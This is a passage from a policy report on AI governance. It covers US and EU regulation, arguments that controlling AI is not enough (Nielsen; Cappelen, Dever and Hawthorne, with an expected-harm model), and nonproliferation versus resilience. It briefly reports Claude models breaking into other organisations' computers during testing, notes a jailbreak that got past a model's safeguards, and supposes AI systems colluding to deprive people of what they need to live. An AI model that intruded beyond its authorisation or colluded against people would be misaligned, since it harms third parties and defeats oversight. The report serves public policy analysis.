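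The administration has since asked for more, though it still prefers working with companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

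Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government, if the developer agrees | Choose trusted partners together with the developer | In force |
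| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |

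The differences matter for cases like the four break-ins by Claude models. A regulator that examined models only before their public release would have been too late to prevent them. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies deploy them even internally. This comes closer to preventing such break-ins, but these four happened during testing itself. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the hacked organisations could have a claim whether or not anyone had tested the model beforehand.

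The same draft contains the nearest American equivalent to Aguirre's caps. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources they put into frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft's sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

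The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the trend Scher and colleagues cite continues, a developer would by then need only about a fifth as much computation to reach a given level of capability. Congress also has to pass a bill first, and companies are proposing weaker ones. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

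Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earns a lot in Europe has good reason to comply. But keeping a model off the European market doesn't stop a developer elsewhere from building it or running it in its own country.

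### Power in the hands of governments

A government that can stop any model can also use that power for its own ends. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June action against Anthropic as arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). The government then acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

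The law provided little protection against this. Just Security explained that the executive order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress, but export controls gave the administration much the same power. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this power in secret, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the same access to the Democrats.

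The James Madison Institute opposes such a choke point, arguing that even a well-intentioned one will eventually become a political tool for whoever is in office. It prefers that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. This could work well with cooperative developers, but it gives the government no way to stop careless ones, who are the main reason to want compulsory rules.

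The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A court might take weeks to decide, so the restriction would have to take effect before the review. A wrongly restricted company could lose weeks of business. This seems acceptable if the alternative is a dangerous model staying on sale during the review, but only if the government has to show its evidence and the court can overturn the restriction.

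An international halt would give governments still more power, since it involves tracking researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects that to happen soon, but someone who expects slower progress, spread across many companies, would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a danger that might never arise.

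They also suggest safeguards, including narrow powers, transparency and control shared among several countries. But their executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. They want changes to the agreement to need the support of only a few countries, so that it can adapt quickly. That would also leave few governments in a position to object if the United States and China used the inspections against their own critics.

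## Why do some argue against relying on control?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people would still be in great danger even if developers and governments got every advanced AI system to do exactly what its owner told it to do. He thinks the danger lies in how much power artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whoever ends up using it. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that if a system is bound to fail eventually, safety measures that delay the failure only make it bigger.

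### An obedient superintelligence

Nielsen's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Superintelligence would greatly speed up science and technology.
2. Some of the new knowledge would let small groups do enormous harm, and people can't get the useful knowledge without the dangerous kind.
3. Somebody will want to do that harm and will find a system that helps, because alignment won't hold for every system.
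4. Aligning individual systems therefore doesn't make the world safe.
5. Alignment also makes AI a better product, so working on it brings superintelligence sooner, before institutions are ready.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) takes the history of physics as evidence that useful and dangerous knowledge come together. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would uncover more knowledge of both kinds. Nielsen concedes that some observations take a long time however clever the observer is, but he expects a superintelligence to remove much of what slows scientists down today.

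The worst outcome would be what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a technology so simple and cheap that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use it to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. The idea is a more extreme version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers technologies that are expensive and hard to build. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise) and an easily made nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed there was a bomb design so simple that he refused to describe it, although building it would still require fissile material.

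Nielsen argues that something cheap can cause immense destruction, though many people feel it can't. His example is fire, which one person can start for nothing. People have known the danger of fire for thousands of years, yet according to an estimate he cites, Americans spent $273 billion protecting themselves against it in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to it.

Some people would also use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to one historian, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, mostly because it was bad at carrying them out. A superintelligence that obeyed such a group would give it the skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

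Nielsen doubts that training every system to refuse will work for long, because armies and open-source groups will disagree with companies about what a system should refuse, and because people can cheaply strip the refusals out of a model they have downloaded. Even a high success rate may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty organisations each have a superintelligence and a 98 per cent chance of keeping it from ever helping with an attack like this. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one organisation fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With a hundred organisations, it is about 87 per cent.

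Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up AI development rests mainly on one case. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano began developing an alignment technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique also made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success helped set off an enormously well-funded race for superintelligence. Nielsen expects later alignment techniques to have the same effect. He says many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

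It is hard to know how much later the race would have started without that technique. Nielsen's advice also contains a tension. He advises people to leave alignment because companies will always pay somebody to do it, and to work on things companies won't pay for, such as governance and society's defences. But if companies can easily replace an alignment researcher, neither her work nor her departure changes their pace much. This weakens the charge that she was making extinction more likely, though the case for her to work on defences is still good because she would be adding something there.

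Nielsen objects to treating an obedient system as a safe one. He compares the problem to fire safety, which takes changes to buildings and cities as well as safer matches. He does support a pause or a slowdown, which counts as direct control here because it would control whether anyone builds the systems at all.

### One superintelligence or many

Readers on LessWrong, an AI safety forum, raised several objections to Nielsen's essay. One reader suggested aligning a superintelligence to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and biologists are warning about mirror life before anyone has made it, so a superintelligence should foresee such dangers too. This could work well for systems that people align this way, but it wouldn't stop an army from training its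 own system to design a new weapon.

The same reader pointed out that AI could kill everyone without inventing anything. If AI systems and robots much like today's came to run most of the world's infrastructure, they could collude and deprive people of what they need to live. Nobody would have discovered a recipe for ruin, and the outcome would depend on whether the systems obeyed. Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence might go rogue, but he treats this as one example of a broader problem. It may still need its own solution.

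A more basic disagreement is about how many superintelligences there will be. One reader who replied to Nielsen argued that society's defences protect people only temporarily, whereas an aligned superintelligence could do so permanently. It would have to be powerful enough to override existing governments, which would resist. Someone else answered that its makers could instruct it to leave institutions alone and intervene only to prevent existential or near-existential disasters. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if a single system ends up dominating all the others, what matters most is whether that system is aligned.

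Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies already supply it. He thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely but also shortened the time until one could appear, though he admits that the question is very complicated. Byrnes has the stronger argument if one system does come to dominate, because preparation elsewhere wouldn't matter much if that system had the wrong goals. Nielsen's position is much stronger if power stays spread among many systems, since aligning one of them wouldn't stop an attacker from using another, and the damage would depend on how well people had prepared.

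Some of the readers disagreed with Nielsen about the facts. One thought that biotechnology and nanotechnology were the only plausible sources of a recipe for ruin, unless scientists are deeply wrong about physics. That would make his programme easier, since a society facing only two such dangers can concentrate its defences. Another thought that America and China were in a race that neither was trying to slow, and that alignment research was the only organised effort to make the result good for people. If superintelligence is coming soon whatever alignment researchers do, they have less reason to worry about speeding it up and more reason to want it aligned.

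### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues would expect alignment to raise the stakes in this way. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, a safety device that would improve her grip. They argue that it would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher before falling and might die, whereas without it she would fall soon and break a few bones.

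They then make the same argument about AI, with four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common decency.** If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

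Together, these claims imply that nobody should provide the safety measures. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument uses expected values because a higher fall isn't always worse. The climber might land on spikes or on pillows, and a more powerful AI might help people build better defences. The argument still works if higher falls are worse on average.

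The argument doesn't apply to every kind of safety. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make the next scalpel more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to decide which premise to give up. They sort the possible answers into optimism, holism and mitigation.

### Whether failure is certain

In their terminology, an optimist rejects the premise that AI is certain to fail. It isn't enough for her to expect fewer disasters, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which will then be larger. She has to expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will:

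- **Bottlenecking.** Every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as an operator, a regulator or a physical switch.
- **The perfection barrier.** Near-perfect safety takes very fine control, and damage doesn't. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** AI can help with safety too. But even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes pull ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it does.

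These are good reasons to think that failure is likely in any given year. To get from there to certainty, one also has to assume that the danger goes on indefinitely. A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Let a system have chance h of failing in each period. The harm from a failure is 1 in the first period and grows by a fifth in every period after that. Safety measures lower h. If the system runs until it fails, then

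expected harm at first failure = Σ h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ × 1.2ᵗ⁻¹ = h ÷ (1 − 1.2(1 − h))

where t counts the periods from 1 and h is greater than one in six. With h = 0.5 this comes to 1.25, and with h = 0.3 it comes to 1.88. The safer system does more expected harm, as Cappelen and colleagues argue.

Now suppose the danger lasts only three periods, perhaps because developers have solved alignment by then or governments have halted development. With h = 0.5, the expected harm is 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.98. With h = 0.3, it is 0.3 × (1 + 0.84 + 0.706) = 0.76, so the expected harm is lower with the safer system.

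| How long the danger lasts | Expected harm, h = 0.5 | Expected harm, h = 0.3 | Chance of no failure, h = 0.5 | Chance of no failure, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 0.98 | 0.76 | 13% | 34% |
| 5 periods | 1.15 | 1.09 | 3% | 17% |
| 6 periods | 1.19 | 1.22 | 2% | 12% |
| No end date | 1.25 | 1.88 | 0% | 0% |

The rows differ only in their end date. Over three periods, the safer system has about a one-in-three chance of never failing, but the premise that failure is certain rules this out. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument depends mostly on that premise, but it needs the others too, so a LessWrong reader was a little unfair to ask whether they were just assuming their conclusion.

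The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Over six periods, the safer system has a 12 per cent chance of never failing, yet its expected harm is slightly higher than the less safe system's. A system with h = 0.1 would have an expected harm of only 0.73 over the same time. In this case, a modest improvement in safety is slightly worse than none, but a large one is much better than either. The model therefore supports the philosophers' warning about half-measures if the danger lasts fairly long, but it doesn't support giving up on safety.

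Harm can't grow by a fifth forever either. Cappelen and colleagues note that a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall is in no more danger after climbing higher. They think AI may be different because it could do things worse than killing everyone, such as enslaving and torturing people. But if extinction is the worst outcome, delaying a failure that would already cause it adds no harm and gives people extra years of life.

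Two of the three philosophers have since taken a more moderate position on the chances of failure. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that each of their challenges to alignment is only a reason to think success less likely, not proof that it will fail. They are also considering failures over thousands of years, which is long enough to make the bottom row of the table relevant. A government choosing safety rules for the next decade may be closer to the top row.

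### What happens after the first failure

So far the model has included only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies that also consider everything that happens afterwards. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. But the total falls from 432,000 deaths to 430,000, so the police should clearly save the village.

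Under the same change to the model, the system keeps running and growing more powerful after each failure, so it can fail again. Over three periods, the total expected harm is h × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44), which is 1.82 when h = 0.5 and 1.09 when h = 0.3. The safer system's expected harm is 40 per cent lower over any number of periods. Withholding safety makes sense only if a small early failure prevents larger ones later.

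A broken ankle ends the climb, but AI developers may well carry on after an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI both continued after Claude models broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody died in those incidents and 10,000 deaths would provoke a much stronger reaction. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their argument applies again to each new climb, since each one goes worse with chalk. This overlooks that a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while a developer whose system fails still has the system.

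Their better answer to the terrorist example is that it assumes the later attacks will happen whatever the police do. If the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, the choice is harder. Safety measures could also bring the worst disaster forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more money and so develops faster. This resembles Nielsen's point about ChatGPT.

Other holists hope that people will learn more from a bigger first failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that institutions could apply the lessons quickly enough, and they consider it a gamble to count on the benefits, since an AI that can cure cancer might also create a terrible virus.

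In their later replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss how an early accident might prevent later ones through "accident leveraging", which means working very hard to get dangerous development banned after an accident. They deny that this justifies causing accidents, or allowing them by standing by when one would normally be expected to help. They also question whether bans would work, at least when they are prompted by unrest over lost jobs. The Luddites failed to stop the textile machines, and a ban in Europe might do nothing to restrain America or China. A terrible AI accident would probably alarm people in more countries than a wave of redundancies would, but countries that kept building would gain the same economic advantage.

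### Softening the fall

The third reply is to reject the premise that later failures are worse, because mitigation can reduce the harm they do, just as a climber with a net can fall from higher up and be hurt less. Mitigation is close to what this report calls harm limitation, but it is broader because Cappelen and colleagues also include some measures that act on the AI system itself, such as making it safe to interrupt.

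Those who argue against relying on control don't object to ordinary mitigation. If we knew that an AI system was going to infect Alice with a deadly virus tomorrow, they agree we should develop an antiviral, provided this doesn't encourage companies to build more powerful systems faster. But they don't expect mitigation to do much about a final catastrophe, because it has the same three problems as prevention. The people and devices that limit harm are fallible too. Even if defences keep up with the danger on average, they will eventually lapse at a bad moment. Mitigation also requires even more precision than prevention, they argue, because damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and death can't be undone at all. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple would take incredibly fine adjustments.

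The ripple analogy fits repairing damage, but much harm limitation happens beforehand and doesn't require such delicacy. For example, dividing a power grid into sections can stop a failure from spreading, even if nobody predicted its path. Such barriers wouldn't help against a catastrophe large enough to destroy everything, so the doubts about a final catastrophe remain.

In the model, limiting harm can change the answer even when failure is certain. If preparation halves the harm in every period, expected harm with no end date falls to 0.63 for h = 0.5 and 0.94 for h = 0.3. The safer system with preparation then does less expected harm than the less safe one without it, which did 1.25. If defences instead improve so quickly that the harm from a failure shrinks by a tenth each period, even as the systems become more powerful, the figures are 0.91 for h = 0.5 and 0.81 for h = 0.3, so more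 safety is better again. Whether defences against AI can improve that quickly depends on the kind of harm.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation can make things worse by delaying failures, because later failures come from more powerful systems. Part of this effect may come from how they define a failure. If generators cut the deaths in a blackout from 12,000 to 3,000, the blackout no longer counts as a failure. The first event that does count then comes later and from a more powerful system, even though the generators saved 9,000 people. Counting the AI's misbehaviour itself as the failure avoids this problem.

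Mitigation could also spread out the dates of failures without changing the average. In the model, a failure that is certain to come in period 5 does 2.07 units of harm. If it is equally likely to come in period 2 or period 8, the average date is the same but the expected harm is (1.2 + 3.58) ÷ 2 = 2.39. The mathematics is right, since moving the failure three periods later adds more harm than moving it three periods earlier removes. But the philosophers don't explain why antivirals or generators would spread the dates out.

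They end their discussion of mitigation by conceding that a measure can be worthwhile, even if it encourages more risk-taking, when it makes accidents both less likely and less severe. Handles fixed to the rock face make a climber less likely to fall, and she can also grab them on the way down to slow herself. She may climb higher because of them and still be hurt less on average, so the handles "could be a great idea". A physical limit on how many districts the grid agent can disconnect works similarly, because it prevents some blackouts and shrinks others.

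### Whether safety makes the fall higher

Some safety measures don't help the climber get higher. Halting AI development, for example, is like persuading her to stop at four feet. Another LessWrong reader objected that Cappelen and colleagues had missed this option, since pausing or halting development is the main measure that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for. The philosophers' argument gives no reason to oppose a halt, and they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the argument's possible consequences.

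The premise also assumes that developers would hold back if they lacked safety methods. A third reader, who worried that their own alignment methods were open to the philosophers' criticism, noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods. If developers will proceed either way, withholding safety methods may only make them fail sooner, and then they will try again.

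The premise is most plausible for measures that make people comfortable with a risk. Flood engineers have known of a similar problem since at least 1945, when the geographer Gilbert White described what is now called the levee effect. According to *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019), good flood protection can make an area feel safer and so encourage building there, which can raise the remaining risk over time. *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* (2022) adds that this extra development may increase the losses if the levee fails. Neither paper measures the size of the effect, so they give reason to check for it but not to expect every levee to do more harm than good.

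The same thing could happen at an electricity company. After ten years without an incident, its managers might let the grid agent control forty districts instead of one and send home the crews who could run the grid by hand. A failure would then be less likely but much worse. Harm limitation can have this effect too, if managers hand over more of the grid because the hospitals now have generators. A town can keep its levee and avoid the problem by refusing permission to build houses behind it. Likewise, the company can keep improving the agent while leaving most of the breakers out of its reach and having crews practice running the grid by hand.

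## Is it better to restrict dangerous capabilities or to prepare for their spread?

A government can try to reduce the misuse of AI by keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more people or states, or it can assume they will spread and prepare to make attacks less damaging. The first approach, called nonproliferation, is a form of direct control, and the second is harm limitation. A government can do both, but they sometimes conflict. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights, a hospital can use the model to look for flaws in its own software, but criminals can also use it to look for the same flaws.

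### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose threatening only rival states with sabotage, because they consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter. They would instead limit terrorists' access to dangerous AI capabilities, borrowing from the rules on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Restrictions would start with high-end AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips are at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to travel between it and several landmarks at known locations, then switch off if it is in the wrong country.

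Companies would also have to guard their models' weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who wants to release them to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose defending against the best foreign intelligence services, because that could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. They worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, since nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. They want states to agree not to release the weights of models that match an expert virologist.

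Finally, companies would build refusals, filters and identity checks into their products, much as Google DeepMind plans to, so that a virologist with a good reason can get help that an anonymous user can't.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that any layer is foolproof, but they expect each to catch some of what the others miss. This works as long as the layers fail separately. But publishing a model's weights removes two layers at once, because the weights are no longer secret and no company can filter users' requests or check their identities. Only the controls on chips remain, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The plan therefore depends heavily on the ban on publishing weights.

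Hendrycks and colleagues prefer restriction to arming the defenders because they think attackers often have the advantage. A virus copies itself while scientists look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The software that runs power stations and waterworks can go years or even decades without repairs, because the operators can't interrupt it or the company that wrote it has closed. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders overlooked. They make an exception for products such as the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates. They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and hold it back if it helps attackers cause a catastrophe.

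### A barrier that gets easier to cross

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release an engineered pathogen, that some people would try, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she thinks an indefinite effort to stop such capabilities from spreading would fail and would greatly reduce people's freedom.

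She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so only a few developers can afford it and a government can keep track of them, but the cost of matching any level of capability that someone has already reached keeps falling. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement.

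Preventing misuse means targeting a fixed set of capabilities. If this year's best model could help a novice black out a region, a much cheaper model will later be able to do the same, and the blackout will last just as long even if far better models exist by then.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology hasn't developed like this, which is one reason nuclear nonproliferation has been workable.

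Restriction can still give defenders more time. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers keep their newest models private for a while and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can start sooner. In her view, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving them meaningful help.

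So Toner accepts some restriction. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they only want to delay open releases by a year or two. She disagrees with them mostly about wording, but her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is more substantial, because their ban on publishing AI models with expert-level virology skills has no end date.

### How long the buffer lasts

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is the easiest part of the buffer to measure. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

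In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly half a year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't mean that the gap has grown again.

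Open-weight models are closer to closed models on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
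|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out, so the buffer was shorter. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September and anyone could download Kimi from 4 November, which left 64 days to prepare for whatever a model at that level could do.

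The true buffer could be longer for two reasons. Companies may reach a score with a private model well before they release one that matches it, as Raschka points out, and they could warn defenders then. Open-weight models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the LessWrong forum, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. It cautions that some of the difference may come from faults at the outside companies that ran the open models for the private tests.

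The buffer could also be shorter if someone steals a closed model's weights or gets around its safeguards before an open-weight rival exists. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Weights that anyone can download may still need expensive computers to run. Toner estimated that a task often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip in only a couple of years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware took a year or less to match the best models on its tests. A criminal group that can rent computers therefore gets a capability within months, and a teenager with a gaming computer may have it soon after.

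### What happens to the price

AI also gets cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years:

cost after two years = $1,000 ÷ 13² = $1,000 ÷ 169 ≈ $5.92

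For a newly reached capability, the price may drop further. Roodman and Bye found that it falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years (75 × 4.7), and the same task would cost about $3.

When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the repaired code before users receive the update. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could use these published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the cost keeps falling at the average rate, the same $6,000 would pay for about a thousand such attacks in two years.

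The real cost of an attack will probably fall more slowly than that. Test questions have clear answers, but a hacker also has to pay for failed attempts and check that the result works. AI companies may also be selling below cost, which would make the technology look too cheap. A serious criminal group can afford $1,000, so the falling price matters mainly because it lets the group attack thousands of small clinics and town councils that weren't worth $1,000 each. It matters less for biological weapons, since cheaper AI doesn't make the materials or the laboratory cheaper.

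Defenders benefit from lower prices too. For a few dollars, a clinic could have a model search its software for flaws, but someone would still have to fix them without shutting down the clinic.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, put even less faith in restriction than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society profoundly but over decades, and they want governments to prepare by building resilience.

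Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often doesn't have enough information to determine whether a request is harmful. A fraudster might use AI to collect personal details from social media, pick out employees to target and write each of them a friendly email. An honest marketing department might do the same. The crime lies in how the fraudster combines the steps, and the model has no information about that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, where they also work against fraudsters who don't use AI.

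This argument is convincing for fraud but weaker for virology. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a company can check who they are before it answers, but it can't check everyone who wants help with an email.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation is brittle. If a country's safety depends on keeping a few models restricted, one leak can remove that protection. The restrictions would also leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would depend on the same models and share their flaws, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they propose several layers of defence, but all of these layers are meant to keep the capability from spreading, and none helps a hospital once the capability has spread.

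Narayanan and Kapoor sort their own proposals into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press
- Building the knowledge and expertise that good policy needs, for example by hiring more technical staff in government
- Measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- Measures that help if AI stays a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging open-weight models

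They think people who disagree about the future of AI should still be able to agree on the first three groups. They disagree with Toner about the last group. She values the months when a new capability stays private, whereas they would cautiously encourage open releases so that more defenders have good tools. They concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, though they doubt that the usual idea of one makes sense.

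### The price of extraordinary powers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI, then asked what would happen if it was wrong. He considered the possibility that AI systems will soon design better AI systems, which will do the same, and that terrifying new capabilities could then appear quickly. Old technologies give little guidance for this, because a car could never turn itself into a fighter jet. Since AI's dangers surprise even the people who build it, he thought governments might need extraordinary rules to keep some products off the market.

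Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary if it addresses anticipated rather than actual harms, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. The export-control order against Anthropic a month later arguably had all three.

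Such powers also tend to grow. Nuclear nonproliferation has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but governments could build most of that system once, because bombs still need enriched uranium. With AI, they would have to tighten the rules whenever a capability became cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers can travel.

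*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes banning the release of open-weight models only above a certain level of danger, and it recommends liability over licensing because good safeguards change every year. These powers are fairly narrow. But the paper also calls for officials to know where every high-end chip is, and the falling cost of AI would push governments to track weaker and weaker chips.

The American government has overreached in restricting software before. It once limited the export of encryption software, proposed that all encryption include a secret way in for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This precedent is a reason for caution about banning useful software, but it is weak evidence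 about how to treat a tool that could help someone start a pandemic.

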